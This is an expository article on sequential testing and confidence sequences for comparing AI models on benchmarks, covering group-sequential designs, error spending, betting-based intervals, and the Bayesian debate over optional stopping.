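*Leads are in percentage points. The standard error is 3.52 points at 200 questions and 2.49 at 400.*

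B's lead of 5 points on the first 200 questions gives z = 1.42, so the evaluator continues under either design. If the lead is still 5 points at 400 questions, z is 2.01, which is significant under O'Brien–Fleming but not under Pocock. An evaluator who has not chosen a design by then can get either verdict from the same data, so the plan has to specify the critical values as well as the looks.

Neither design has much power at 400 questions, because 400 is too few for a lead of this size. For 80% power to detect a 3-point lead, the evaluator needs the 2,170 questions of the fixed plan plus a small allowance for the extra look:

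| Design | Maximum number of questions | Average if the models are equal | Average if the lead is 3 points | Average if the lead is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 2,170 | 2,170 | 2,170 | 2,170 |
| Pocock, two looks | 2,410 | 2,370 | 1,850 | 1,320 |
| O'Brien–Fleming, two looks | 2,190 | 2,180 | 1,960 | 1,420 |

The O'Brien–Fleming design adds about 20 questions to the maximum and saves 750 on average if the true lead is 5 points. This largely answers the objection that a fixed sample wastes data when one model is far ahead. At $3.26 per agent task, running two models on 750 tasks costs about $4,900. Pocock's design saves somewhat more when the lead is large but requires planning for 11% more questions.

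Both designs save almost no questions if the models are equal, because the results rarely cross a stopping boundary. A *futility* rule shortens these runs by ending them when a significant result has become unlikely. Suppose the evaluator only wants to know whether B is better, uses the O'Brien–Fleming design, and stops if B is not ahead at the first look. If the models are equal, the average number of questions falls from 2,180 to about 1,640. If B is 3 points better, the rule reduces power by less than half a percentage point. The FDA draft recommends making such rules nonbinding, which means calculating the critical values as if the rules did not exist. The evaluator can then ignore the futility rule and continue without raising the false-positive rate above its limit.

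Agent evaluations often run many tasks in parallel, so some are still unfinished when the evaluator decides to stop. Clinical trials have the same problem with patients whose results arrive after the interim analysis, and the draft asks researchers to report the results with and without those patients. Evaluators have an extra reason to finish the outstanding tasks, because the slowest ones are probably harder than average and leaving them out could bias both scores.

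### Looks at unplanned times

The original critical values from Pocock and from O'Brien and Fleming assume that the evaluator fixes the number and spacing of looks beforehand. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets relaxed this assumption with *error spending*, in which the evaluator fixes only the maximum sample and a rule for how much of the 5% may be used by any point in the run. The critical value at each look depends on how much has already been used.

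A simple rule is to divide the 5% among the looks in proportion to the data each one adds. With a maximum of 400 questions, a first look at 200 can use 2.5%, which gives a critical value of 2.24. The look at 400 uses the other 2.5%, and its critical value is about 2.13. If a server fails after 150 questions and the evaluator decides to analyse those, that look can use 150/400 of the 5%, or 1.875%, and its critical value is 2.35. Software then calculates the critical value for the next look from the number of questions the two looks share.

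The guarantee assumes that the timing of the looks does not depend on the lead. An evaluator who sees a z of 2.1 and schedules another look ten questions later violates this assumption, although usually with little effect on the error rate. The maximum sample size is a stricter limit, because after 400 questions the evaluator has used the whole 5% and has none left for a look at 600. An evaluator who tested the first 200 questions against the usual 1.96 would have used the whole 5% at that look.

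### What the correction leaves in the estimate

Even with a stricter threshold, runs that stop early still exaggerate the lead. When the true lead is 3 points, runs that cross Pocock's boundary at 200 questions show an average lead of about 9.3 points. The FDA therefore asks in its draft for estimates and intervals that account for the early looks.

One standard adjustment finds the true lead at which the average observed lead, across all runs of the design, would equal the lead actually observed. Suppose B leads by 8 points at the first look and the evaluator stops under Pocock's rule. With a true lead of 7.3 points, the average observed lead under this design is 8.0, so the adjusted estimate is 7.3. The change is small because this method corrects only the bias across all runs, not the much larger exaggeration among runs that stop early.

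The simplest interval uses the design's critical value in place of 1.96. With a Pocock design, a 5-point lead for B has an interval from −2.7 to 12.7 after 200 questions and from −0.4 to 10.4 after 400. In 95% of runs, the intervals at both looks contain the true lead.

### Letting the lead set the size of the second batch

Some evaluators prefer to see the first result before deciding how many questions to add. The FDA draft warns that choosing the sample size from the interim effect can more than double the false-positive rate if the analysis ignores the choice. This can happen even if the evaluator never stops at the first look, because adding only a few questions after a lucky start preserves the luck, while adding many after an unlucky start dilutes it.

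A combination test prevents this. The evaluator calculates z separately for each batch and adds the two values using weights fixed in advance, regardless of the second batch's actual size. With equal weights, the combined statistic is (z₁ + z₂)/√2. If the models are equal, z₂ has the same distribution whether the second batch has 200 questions or 2,000, so comparing the combined statistic with 1.96 keeps the false-positive rate at 5%.

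In the example, z₁ is 1.42, so z₂ has to reach 1.35. That takes a lead of 4.8 points on 200 new questions or 2.4 points on 800. If B is really 3 points better, the chance of reaching that threshold is about 31% with 200 new questions and 64% with 800. One drawback is that, with 800 new questions, each of the original 200 counts twice as much as each new one. Another is that the evaluator cannot declare a winner at the first look unless the plan included a boundary for that too.

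In a clinical trial, knowing the interim results can change how doctors and patients behave. In a model evaluation, the interim score doesn't affect the model, but engineers who know that model B is behind may fix its prompt or answer parser halfway through. The second batch would then measure a different system, and no weighting of the two batches corrects for that.

### Sequential testing on 206 vision-language models

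Arviv and colleagues tested Pocock's approach to group-sequential evaluation on stored results from the Open VLM Leaderboard. They combined six datasets with about 14,400 questions in total, started each evaluation with 600 questions, and added 100 at a time. For single scores, reaching a confidence interval half-width of 3 points took about 15% of the questions, 2.5 points about 20%, and 2 points about 30%.

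Part of the saving comes from the leaderboard giving each dataset equal weight in its overall score, although the smallest has 951 questions and the largest 7,299. Once the small datasets have been used up, further questions from the large ones barely narrow the interval. Using all 14,400 questions instead of 8,000 reduced the interval's full width from 2.9 points to 2.7.

They also compared 1,000 pairs drawn from the 50 best models. The sequential method found a significant difference in 76% of pairs, against 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 questions, but it could use up to 12 times as many questions. It used the whole benchmark on the 24% of pairs it failed to separate, and those pairs alone add nearly 3,500 questions to the average per pair. Every other pair used at least 600, so the overall average was at least 3,900, more than three times the fixed sample.

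The difference between 76% and 55% is therefore largely due to the amount of data. With the same number of questions, a fixed sample is more likely to separate a pair, as the paper acknowledges, because its single test needs no correction for early looks. A fixed run of the full benchmark would probably have separated about as many pairs as the sequential method, or slightly more. The benefit of the sequential method is that it can stop early on easy pairs. When the models differed by more than 2 points, it usually avoided at least 60% of the questions. The paper does not compare it with a fixed sample of the same average size, a comparison that would have shown how much this flexibility helps.

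It also does not correct for testing 1,000 pairs. If all the models had been equally good, a 5% test would still have found a significant difference in about 50 pairs. Since nobody knows the models' true ranking, the 76% is the share of pairs with significant results, some of which may be wrong. The paper's criticism that users of a fixed sample cannot see when it fails applies only if they do not calculate an interval. In the running example, the interval from −2 to 12 makes the failure obvious.

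Arviv and colleagues write that a user can in principle stop for any reason and keep the statistical guarantees. This is true of the intervals' coverage, although the reported lead can still be biased. With Pocock's critical value, in 95% of runs the intervals contain the true lead at every planned look, so the evaluator may stop at any of these looks because the money ran out, the interval is narrow enough, or B is ahead.

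The method assumes that the evaluator fixes the number of looks in advance, as the paper says earlier, so the claim does not cover continuing for any reason. After two looks with a critical value of 2.18, a third look at 600 questions with the same value raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 6.5%. The leaderboard study's last look came when the questions ran out, but an evaluator who can write more questions has to choose the last look in advance.

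Showing that two models are equivalent takes more data than many evaluators expect. Arviv and colleagues stop testing when the difference falls within a margin of 2 points. For A and B, a 95% interval that fits inside that margin would take about 2,400 questions, even if the measured lead were zero.

### When the evaluator planned nothing

The FDA draft doesn't cover unplanned changes, and none of these designs can be applied afterwards. An evaluator who didn't plan a second look and has seen a disappointing confidence interval on 200 questions can continue honestly in two ways.

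One option is to run a fresh sample and analyse it alone, using the first 200 questions only to plan it. The new sample's interval has the usual coverage and its estimate is unbiased, provided that the evaluator publishes the result whatever it is. Because the analysis leaves out the first 200 questions, matching the precision of 400 pooled questions takes 400 new ones, or 600 in total. Detecting a 5-point lead with 80% power takes 780 new questions. With only 200 new questions, the chance of detecting that lead is about 30%, compared with a little over half if the evaluator pooled all 400.

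Repeat runs of the same 200 questions do not count as a fresh sample, so this fix can't be used on a benchmark with no unused questions until someone writes more.

Testing a fresh sample separately also leaves the overall false positive rate above 5% if the evaluator would have announced a winner after a significant first result. That policy gives two chances of a false positive, so the overall rate is 5% plus 5% of the remaining 95%, or 9.75%, which is higher than the 8.3% from pooling. The 5% rate applies only to the second test on its own. For it to apply to everything the evaluator announces, the evaluator would also have had to confirm a significant first result with a fresh sample.

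The other way is to pool all the data and report the inflated error rate. Sagarin, Ambler and Lee (2014), in *An Ethical Approach to Peeking at Data*, calculated this rate from the size of the first sample, the number of observations added, the significance threshold, and the largest initial p-value at which the researcher would have added data. If the researcher adds data only once, the rate cannot exceed 9.75%. It approaches this limit when the added data far outnumber the first sample, because the two tests are then almost independent. Sagarin and colleagues proposed a statistic, p-augmented, for disclosing the inflation, and an R library by Hussey calculates it.

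For B's lead, with a first p-value of about 0.16 and a sample that doubled once, the rate is between 6.4% and 8.3%. The lower figure applies if the evaluator would have stopped had the first p-value been any higher, and the upper one if they would have added data after any non-significant result. Reporting the whole range is safer than choosing one figure, since the evaluator may not know what they would have done. Both figures assume the evaluator would not have added a third batch.

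Disclosure requires no extra questions and keeps all the data, but it leaves the evaluator with a weaker claim. If B leads by exactly 5 points on all 400 questions, the ordinary p-value is 0.044, but a reader who requires a false-positive rate of 5% should not accept the lead as significant. The estimate is also still biased, so the evaluator should publish the lead on each batch as well as the pooled lead. A lead of 5 points on the first 200 questions and 5 on the next 200 is more reassuring than 9 followed by 1, though the pooled lead is the same.

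## Confidence intervals that stay valid at any stopping point

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, constructed so that, with a stated probability, every interval contains the true value. The evaluator can check the interval after every item and keep adding items for as long as the budget lasts, without fixing the last look in advance as group-sequential designs require. The idea goes back at least to a 1967 paper by Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins.

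### One guarantee for all sample sizes

Let θ be the true value and Cₙ the interval after n items. An ordinary 95% interval has this property:

for every n, P(θ is in Cₙ) ≥ 95%

A 95% confidence sequence has a stronger one:

P(for every n, θ is in Cₙ) ≥ 95%

*Confidence Horizons* (2026) points out that a confidence sequence differs from ordinary confidence intervals by putting "for every n" inside the probability. In at least 95% of evaluations, a 95% confidence sequence contains the true value at every sample size, whereas with ordinary intervals the share of evaluations that miss it at least once grows with every look at the data.

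Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) show in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* that the second property is equivalent to 95% coverage at whatever point the evaluator stops. The reason for stopping does not matter, so coverage is the same whether the evaluator adds data because of the result or because the interval is too wide. It holds even if the evaluator looks back over the finished run and reports the interval most favourable to model B.

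### Betting against a candidate value

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, construct confidence sequences from imaginary bets. To check whether a model's true score could be m, a bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and places a bet before each item. Let Xᵢ be 1 if the model passes item i and 0 if it fails. After n items, the bettor's wealth is:

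Wₙ(m) = (1 + λ₁(X₁ − m)) × (1 + λ₂(X₂ − m)) × … × (1 + λₙ(Xₙ − m))

The number λᵢ is the size of the bet on item i, positive for a bet on a pass and negative for a bet on a failure. The bettor may use all earlier results to choose λᵢ but must choose it before seeing item i, and may never bet so much that wealth could fall below zero.

If the true score is m, Xᵢ − m averages zero, so every factor in the product averages 1 and no betting strategy makes a profit on average. If the true score differs from m, someone who bets on the right side with sensible stakes will eventually become rich.

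*Ville's inequality*, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how often a bettor can get rich by luck. If m is the true score, the game is fair, and the chance that a bettor who starts with 1 ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For α = 5%, the threshold is 20. Suppose 1,000 bettors each start with 1 and stop if they reach 20. Because the game is fair, they hold 1,000 in total on average. Nobody's wealth can be negative, so on average at most 50 of them can have reached 20.

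The evaluator runs one such game for every value of m from 0% to 100%. After n items, the interval contains every value against which the bettor's wealth has stayed below 20. It excludes the true value only if the bettor's wealth against that value reaches 20, which happens in at most 5% of evaluations.

Model A, for example, answered 120 of 200 questions correctly. Suppose the bettor against m = 50% stakes a fifth of their wealth on a pass each time (λ = 0.4). Each pass multiplies wealth by 1.2 and each failure multiplies it by 0.8, so wealth ends at 1.2¹²⁰ × 0.8⁸⁰, or about 56, and the evaluator can exclude 50%. Against m = 55%, the best constant stake multiplies wealth by 1.091 after a pass and 0.889 after a failure. Wealth then reaches only about 2.8 after the 200 questions, so 55% stays in the interval.

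A bettor who does not know whether the true score is above or below m can use half the starting wealth to bet on each side. In the first game, this would leave the bettor with at least 28, which is still enough to exclude 50%.

### Carrying evidence from one batch to the next

The bettor's wealth is an *e-value*, a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. A large e-value is evidence against the hypothesis, and rejecting the hypothesis when the e-value reaches 20 keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5%.

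If A and B are equally good, each disagreement is a fair coin toss. B won 30 of the 50 disagreements in the first 200 questions. A bettor who staked a fifth of current wealth on B each time would have 1.2³⁰ × 0.8²⁰, or about 2.7, times their starting wealth, far below 20 times.

The evaluator runs 200 more questions because this result was disappointing. If B again wins by 30 to 20, the new batch also has an e-value of 2.7, and the evaluator may multiply the two to get 7.5. A third batch with the same result would bring the product to 20.5, enough to reject equality.

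The multiplication is valid even though the first result prompted the second batch. If the models are equal, bets on the new questions are fair whatever happened on the old ones, so no rule for deciding when to continue can raise the expected wealth.

Multiplying p-values from separate batches does not give a valid p-value. If two independent batches each give a p-value of 0.16, the product is about 0.026, but a product that small would occur about 12% of the time if the models were equally good.

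The example makes the method look better than it is, because a fifth is the ideal stake for someone who already knows that B wins 60% of disagreements. A bettor who doesn't know this could divide the starting wealth evenly among all possible win rates for B, from 0% to 100%. After the first 200 questions, that bettor would have 0.47, less than at the start. If B kept winning 60% of disagreements, the bettor would need about 280 disagreements, or 1,100 questions, to reach 20. An ordinary test, run once at a planned sample size, would need about 380 questions for the same 5-point lead.

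The evaluator also has to choose the method before looking at any results. Suppose someone calculates an ordinary interval on 200 questions and switches to a confidence sequence only because the interval includes zero. If it had excluded zero, they would have announced a winner. Each method can produce a false positive in up to 5% of evaluations, so the combined rate could be as high as 10%.

### How much wider the intervals are

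Howard and colleagues give a simple formula for a confidence sequence. For pass-or-fail items, the half-width is:

h = 0.85 × √((ln ln(2n) + 0.72 ln(10.4/α))/n)

With 1,000 items and α = 0.05, ln ln(2,000) is 2.03 and 0.72 ln(208) is 3.84. The half-width is therefore 0.85 × √(5.87/1,000), or 6.5 points. An ordinary interval at a score of 50% has a half-width of 3.1 points.

Much of this gap comes from approximations that keep the formula short, and its authors do not recommend it unless simplicity is vital. They favour a *mixture*, which averages the wealth from many different bet sizes. Their normal mixture has the half-width

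h = √((n + ρ) × ln((n + ρ)/(α²ρ)))/(2n)

where ρ sets the sample size at which the interval is tightest relative to an ordinary one. For 1,000 items, ρ should be about 122. The half-width at that size is then 4.8 points:

| Items | Ordinary interval, score of 50% | Normal mixture tuned to 1,000 items | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±6.9 | ±11.8 | ±14.3 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±4.8 | ±6.5 |
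| 10,000 | ±1.0 | ±1.6 | ±2.1 |

At the sample size it is tuned for, the mixture interval extends about 3.0 standard errors on either side of the score, compared with 1.96 for the ordinary interval and 2.41 for Pocock's design with five planned looks. To match the ordinary interval's ±3.1 points, an evaluator would need about 2,400 items with a mixture tuned to that size, or about 4,550 with the simple formula.

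Tuning the interval to be narrower at one sample size makes it wider at others, but a bad guess about the final size widens it only a little. At 100 times the sample size it was tuned for, the mixture interval extends only about 3.6 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

Both formulas assume the largest variance that pass-or-fail scores can have, so they give the same width at a score of 90% as at 50%. Betting methods can give narrower intervals by adjusting the bets to earlier results. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas estimate the variance from the items so far and bet more when it is low. In their simulations, the intervals were about as wide as those from other methods when the true score was 50%, and much narrower when the data were skewed and had low variance.

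Even the simple bettor who divides the starting wealth evenly among all possible success rates gets a narrower interval than the normal mixture at high scores. After 900 passes in 1,000 items, that bettor's interval runs from 86.2% to 93.1%, or roughly ±3.5 points, compared with ±4.8 for the normal mixture and ±1.9 for an ordinary interval. At a score of 50%, the bettor's interval is wider than the mixture's, at ±5.6 points.

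The variance matters even more when comparing two models. A worst-case formula must allow for A and B disagreeing on every question, and even a mixture tuned to 200 questions would give B's lead a half-width of about 21 points. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) gives a large-sample version whose width depends on the variance of the data, as an ordinary interval's does. With the variance of 0.2475 from the running example, the half-width would be about 10.7 points, compared with 6.9 for the ordinary interval. Its guarantee is approximate, so the evaluator should wait for more than a handful of questions before first checking the interval.

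### Choosing which questions to mark

Two methods from 2026 try to offset some of this disadvantage by selecting questions that are likely to be informative. Both use predictions of how the tested model will do, and bad predictions widen the interval but don't invalidate it.

*CELEUS* is for cases where marking answers is expensive, such as when people must judge them. The tested model first answers every question in a large pool. A much smaller model, usually Llama-3-8B, then predicts each answer's mark without seeing the correct answer. The method selects answers for marking one at a time, favouring those whose predictions seem least reliable, and uses each mark to correct the average of the predictions. A correction counts for more if the question was unlikely to be selected, which keeps the selection from biasing the bets.

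The goal was a 95% interval with a total width of 5 points, or about ±2.5. The baseline used a standard betting method on randomly chosen questions, without predictions:

| Dataset | Marked answers, baseline | Marked answers, *CELEUS* without predictions | Marked answers, full *CELEUS* |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
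| AG News (topics of news articles) | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

The full method saved 54% to 62% of the marking. Much of this saving came from how it builds the interval, since the version without predictions saved 37% to 46%. Predictions and selective marking together saved 18% to 37% of the remaining marking.

These savings are relative to another method that allows stopping at any time. A fixed sample of 1,537 random questions would have been enough for an ordinary interval of ±2.5 points at any score, about half of what *CELEUS* needed on its best dataset. An evaluator who wants only this precision on a pass-or-fail score can therefore mark fewer questions by fixing the sample in advance. *CELEUS* also saves no runs of the tested model, which had to answer all 115,700 questions in the MMLU pool, so it offers little on benchmarks that a script can mark.

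The paper also tests Cer-Eval, an earlier method without such a guarantee. Cer-Eval groups the questions using the same results from which it calculates the interval. In simulations with a known true value, its nominal 95% intervals missed that value 16.1% of the time at the stopping point, compared with 2.1% for *CELEUS*.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, aim instead to run the tested model fewer times. Their method predicts the model's chance of answering each question correctly, based on records of which questions earlier models got right. It then picks the question that should shrink the interval most and updates the predictions after every answer.

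They tried two ways of calculating the wealth. One is a bet like those above. The other compares each answer's probability under the predicted chances with its probability under the closest set of chances that averages to the candidate value. The second way usually needed fewer questions when the true chances were known. When the chances were predicted from earlier models, its performance worsened more than the first's if the new model differed from the old ones.

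No rule for selecting questions was best in every simulated case, and choosing questions at random was often competitive. Selective rules give some questions a very low chance of selection, so a single answer to one of them can carry a large weight. The bettor must then keep every bet small to avoid bankruptcy, which slows the growth of wealth. The paper is preliminary. It tests the method on synthetic data and reports no overall percentage saved. So far, it gives evaluators little reason to replace random sampling.

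### Benchmarks with several parts

Many benchmarks combine several subjects or types of task. In *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, Hait (2026) compares two ways of building a confidence sequence for the weighted average of the scores on each part. If the evaluator fixed the weights in advance and needs only the overall result, one sequence is enough. The evaluator draws each question from a part chosen at random according to those weights and treats the results as a single stream.

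The alternative is to keep a separate sequence for each part and add up their weighted half-widths. The evaluator can then report every part and change the weights later, but the overall interval is much wider. With J equally weighted parts of similar difficulty, each part gets 1/J of the questions, which makes its interval √J times as wide. Each interval also needs a higher confidence level so that they all hold at once. For four parts and the normal mixture above, the overall interval would be about 2.3 times as wide as with a single stream, so matching the single stream's precision would take more than five times as many questions.

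An evaluator who mainly wants to know which model is better overall should therefore use the single stream. Separate sequences are worth their drawbacks if, for example, a regulator needs a reliable result for each type of dangerous task.

### What the guarantee leaves out

A confidence sequence does not remove the bias in an estimate when the stopping point depends on the data. Suppose B's true lead is 3 points and the evaluator stops at 200 questions because the large-sample sequence has just excluded zero. The measured lead must then be about 10.7 points, more than three times the true lead. The interval, from just above zero to about 21, still contains 3. *CELEUS* likewise gives an estimate that is unbiased at a fixed sample size but not when sampling stops based on the interval's width.

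The guarantee also applies to only one series of results at a time. If an evaluator tries ten prompts, keeps a 95% sequence for each and reports the one with the highest score, at least one of the ten sequences can miss its true value in up to 40% of such evaluations, assuming independent errors. Raising each sequence to 99.5% restores 95% for all ten together. With the normal mixture at 1,000 items, the half-width then increases from 4.8 to 6.0 points. Choosing among metrics requires the same correction. The evaluator may also average the e-values from all ten prompts, because an average of e-values is still an e-value, but may not pick the largest. Either correction works only if the evaluator counts every prompt tried, including those abandoned early.

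The bets are fair only if each new item is, on average, as hard as the pool the score is meant to describe, whatever came before it. A benchmark that starts with its easy questions violates this condition. So do repeat runs counted as new items, because earlier results help predict the next one. If several questions share a passage, the evaluator should bet on each passage's average score instead of on each question. Randomizing the question order fixes the problem of easy questions coming first, but a confidence sequence, like an ordinary interval, does not correct for bias in how the benchmark's makers chose the questions.

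## Whether the stopping rule changes what the data show

Confidence sequences let an evaluator stop collecting data for any reason, but their intervals are wider. Many Bayesian statisticians think the extra width is unnecessary. In their view, the reason for stopping doesn't change what the data show, so two evaluators with the same 400 results have the same evidence, even if one planned 400 questions and the other added 200 after disappointing results on the first 200. Their opponents reply that the strength of the evidence also depends on the procedure that produced it. Statisticians have argued about this since at least the 1950s.

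### Nine heads and three tails

Suppose someone tosses a coin 12 times, gets 9 heads and 3 tails, and wants to know whether the coin favours heads. The one-sided p-value is the probability that a fair coin would give a result at least this favourable to heads. If the plan was to toss 12 times, a result at least this favourable is 9 or more heads. This happens in 299 of the 4,096 possible sequences, so the p-value is 0.073.

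If the plan was to stop at the third tail, a longer series would have favoured heads more. A fair coin takes 12 or more tosses to reach its third tail when the first 11 contain at most two tails. This happens in 67 of 2,048 sequences, so the p-value is 0.033. At the 5% level, the test rejects a fair coin under this plan but not under the other, although the tosses were the same.

The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed data for each possible value of θ, the coin's chance of heads. It is 220θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the first plan and 55θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the second. The factors 220 and 55 are the numbers of possible orders of the tosses, and the second is smaller because the last toss had to be a tail. The first likelihood is four times the second at every θ, so the ratio of the likelihoods of any two values of θ is the same under both plans. For example, a 75% chance of heads fits the data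 4.8 times as well as a fair coin under either plan.

According to the *likelihood principle*, two results with proportional likelihoods provide the same evidence about θ. This implies the *stopping rule principle*, that a stopping rule based only on the observed data does not affect the evidence. Significance tests violate both principles because a p-value includes the probabilities of results that did not occur, and the stopping rule determines which results those are.

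The same coin arithmetic applies when two models are equally good and B wins 9 of their 12 disagreements. *Eliezer's example on Bayesian statistics is wr... oops*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a shorter sequence of five heads followed by a tail. The p-value is 0.22 if the plan was to toss six times and 0.03 if it was to toss until the first tail. Part of this gap is unrelated to the stopping rule, because the 0.22 includes results that favour tails and the 0.03 does not. Counting only results that favour heads gives 0.11 for six planned tosses. The post's author set out to refute the argument for ignoring the stopping rule but ended up accepting it.

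### Why the rule cancels out

Let sₖ be the probability that the evaluator stops after k results, given what those results were. The probability of getting exactly the results x₁ to xₙ and then stopping is:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | θ) × (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₙ₋₁) × sₙ

Bayes' theorem multiplies the likelihood by the prior for each value of θ and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The stopping terms in the likelihood do not contain θ, so they multiply every product by the same number, which the rescaling removes. The posterior is therefore the same as for a sample of n planned in advance. This requires that the decision to stop depended only on the recorded results or on something unrelated to θ, such as the budget, and that the prior is the same whatever the stopping rule.

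Suppose an evaluator compares models A and B on 200 questions and adds 200 more only if the result is not significant. Of the runs that would show B leading by exactly 5 points on all 400 questions, about 22% would have been significant at 200, so the evaluator would have stopped there. This share is the same whether the models are equal or B is really 5 points better, because it depends only on how a given total divides between the two halves. A 5-point lead on 400 questions therefore remains 7.5 times as probable if B is 5 points better than if the models are equal. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* similarly explains that stopping at significance makes data near the threshold especially common, but under both hypotheses.

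The statistician George Barnard argued for ignoring the stopping rule in the 1940s. Leonard Savage, another statistician, heard the idea from him in 1952 and, by his own account, thought it scandalously wrong, but he later became one of its main defenders. *Optional stopping* (Rouder, 2014) quotes a 1963 paper in which Savage, Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman say that researchers may collect data until they have proved their point or run out of time, money or patience. James Berger and Robert Wolpert defended the likelihood principle in a book in the 1980s.

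In *Beautiful Probability*, Yudkowsky (2008) uses an example from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Two medical researchers each treat 100 patients and cure 70. One had planned to treat 100, while the other had planned to continue until the data showed a cure rate definitely above 60%. Yudkowsky argues that both sets of results support the same conclusion. Whichever researcher collected them, the results are 8.7 times as likely if the true cure rate is 70% as they are if it is 60%. He contrasts the single answer that probability theory gives with statisticians' use of separate methods, each with its own justification.

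### Steering a test to its conclusion

The philosopher Deborah Mayo gives the main argument on the other side, most fully in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). She holds that a claim has passed a severe test only if the procedure would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. By this standard, testing at 200 questions and again at 400 is less severe than testing once, because its false-positive rate is 8.3% instead of 5%. Continuing without limit until the result is significant tests nothing, because it always ends in a significant result, whether or not the claim is true. Mayo objects that the likelihood principle makes this fact irrelevant once the data are in.

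Peter Armitage, one of the statisticians who calculated the error rates for repeated looks, had raised a similar objection with Savage at a meeting in 1959. He accepted that the likelihood does not depend on the stopping rule, but he thought readers would be misled if they did not know that an investigator had deliberately stopped once the data were far enough from the hypothesis.

Bayesians reply that nobody can steer a posterior the way they can steer a p-value. Yudkowsky's version, in the LessWrong post, is that no honest procedure can move a Bayesian in a direction the Bayesian could have predicted. If some results would raise the probability that B is better, others must lower it, and the expected change is zero.

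A commenter there objects that balancing on average leaves room for manipulation when a decision depends on a threshold. An evaluator can design a run to maximise the chance of reaching odds of 10 to 1. If the models are equal, that chance is at most 10%, by the betting argument that underlies e-values. The chance of a significant p-value has no such limit.

The ceiling no longer applies if the evaluator chooses the competing hypothesis after seeing the data. A lead of 1.96 standard errors is 6.8 times as probable if the true lead equals the observed one as it is if the models are equal. By checking the results enough times as data are added, an evaluator can make this ratio as large as they like, just as they can make the p-value as small as they like. A Bayesian has to spread the prior over many possible leads before the run, and most of those leads will fit the data badly, which lowers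 the overall odds.

A researcher can also use the stopping rule to steer the result when neither hypothesis is true. Rouder simulated data with a true effect of zero and compared two hypotheses, a small positive effect and an equally small negative one. Sampling stopped when the odds reached 10 to 1 for the positive effect, or at 80 observations. The odds reached 10 to 1 for the positive effect about twice as often as for the negative one. Rouder argued that odds between two badly wrong models are meaningless under any stopping rule, so the rule was not at fault.

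This problem can easily arise in model comparisons. If models A and B are equally good, an evaluator who considers only whether A is better or B is better is comparing two false hypotheses. The odds then drift up and down as data come in, and the evaluator can keep adding data until the odds favour B.

### Rouder's simulations

In 2014, Erica Yu and colleagues reported that many researchers use interim results to decide when to stop collecting data, and argued that this also distorts Bayes factors, the ratios of how well two hypotheses predict the data. Sanborn and Hills accepted that the Bayesian interpretation is correct under any stopping rule, but showed that the rule can make misleading Bayes factors more common. Rouder replied that both groups had judged Bayesian statistics by the wrong standard, because they assumed that a particular hypothesis was true and calculated how often the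 odds would be misleading. A researcher who has the data but doesn't know which hypothesis is true needs to know whether odds of 10 to 1 are right about ten times for every time they are wrong.

Rouder tested this by simulating 20,000 experiments with no effect and 20,000 with an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, each with 10 observations. Among experiments with odds of about 3.5 to 1 in favour of no effect, 3,072 had no effect and 858 had an effect, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. He then let each experiment continue until the odds reached 10 to 1 in either direction or it had 25 observations. The distribution of the odds changed completely, with clusters at the stopping points, but the odds still matched the actual proportions.

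The posterior odds were also accurate when he stopped at the first p-value below 0.05, even though this rule inflated the false-positive rate. About 11.5% of the simulated experiments with no effect reached significance, more than twice the nominal rate. Many of these false positives had odds of only about 2.5 to 1 in favour of an effect, so a Bayesian would not have treated them as discoveries.

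In these simulations, Rouder drew the true effects from the same prior that he used to calculate the odds. A commenter on Gelman's post *Stopping rules and Bayesian analysis* calls this unrealistic, since a real effect has one fixed value and nobody's prior matches the distribution of effects exactly. He fixed the effect at zero in his own simulation and reports that optional stopping could make a wrong conclusion more than 15 times as likely. Another commenter, Carlos Ungil, answers that the comparison is unfair because, under the stopping rule principle, a run that stops after 4 observations is as informative as a planned run of 4, not a planned run of 400.

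### When the prior is only a convenience

de Heide and Grünwald (2020), in *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians*, agree that Rouder's result is correct for a researcher who believes the prior. But most researchers use a default prior, which someone else chose for its mathematical properties. One popular default for the size of an effect gives more than a 5% probability to positive effects of six standard deviations or more, which hardly anyone would expect in practice. If the prior does not describe the effects that researchers are likely to meet, accuracy averaged over that prior is of little use to them.

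They therefore repeated the test with a fixed true effect of 0.3 standard deviations. The stated odds were somewhat inaccurate with 10 planned observations, and much more so when sampling could stop early at odds of 10 to 1. Runs that stopped early overstated the evidence for an effect. The odds stayed accurate at every fixed value only when the quantity being fixed was a certain kind of background quantity, such as the variance in a t-test, and only with one special kind of prior.

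Some default priors violate the stopping rule principle because they change with the design. For the 9 heads and 3 tails, Harold Jeffreys's standard recipe for choosing a prior gives an average posterior chance of heads of 73% if the plan was 12 tosses and 76% if the plan was to stop at the third tail. A Bayesian who follows the recipe therefore violates the likelihood principle in its best-known example. Jeffreys's prior for a fixed number of tosses also makes a chance of heads within one percentage point of 0% or 100% ten times as probable as one within a point of 50%. De Heide and Grünwald asked several Bayesians who use this prior whether they would accept a bet at the odds it implies, and most refused.

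*Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2018, preprint) includes a test similar to comparing two models on separate sets of questions. It uses a default Bayes factor to compare the shares of men and women who vote for a party. In one version, the true shares were either 50% in both groups or 45% in one and 55% in the other. With the sample fixed at 100 people per group, the stated odds were roughly right, but under optional stopping they were no longer even roughly linearly related to the true odds. This Bayes factor also failed to control the false-positive rate. Pairing the models' answers on shared questions avoids that part of the problem. If the models are equally accurate, each is equally likely to be the correct one when only one is right, so there is no unknown accuracy to average over.

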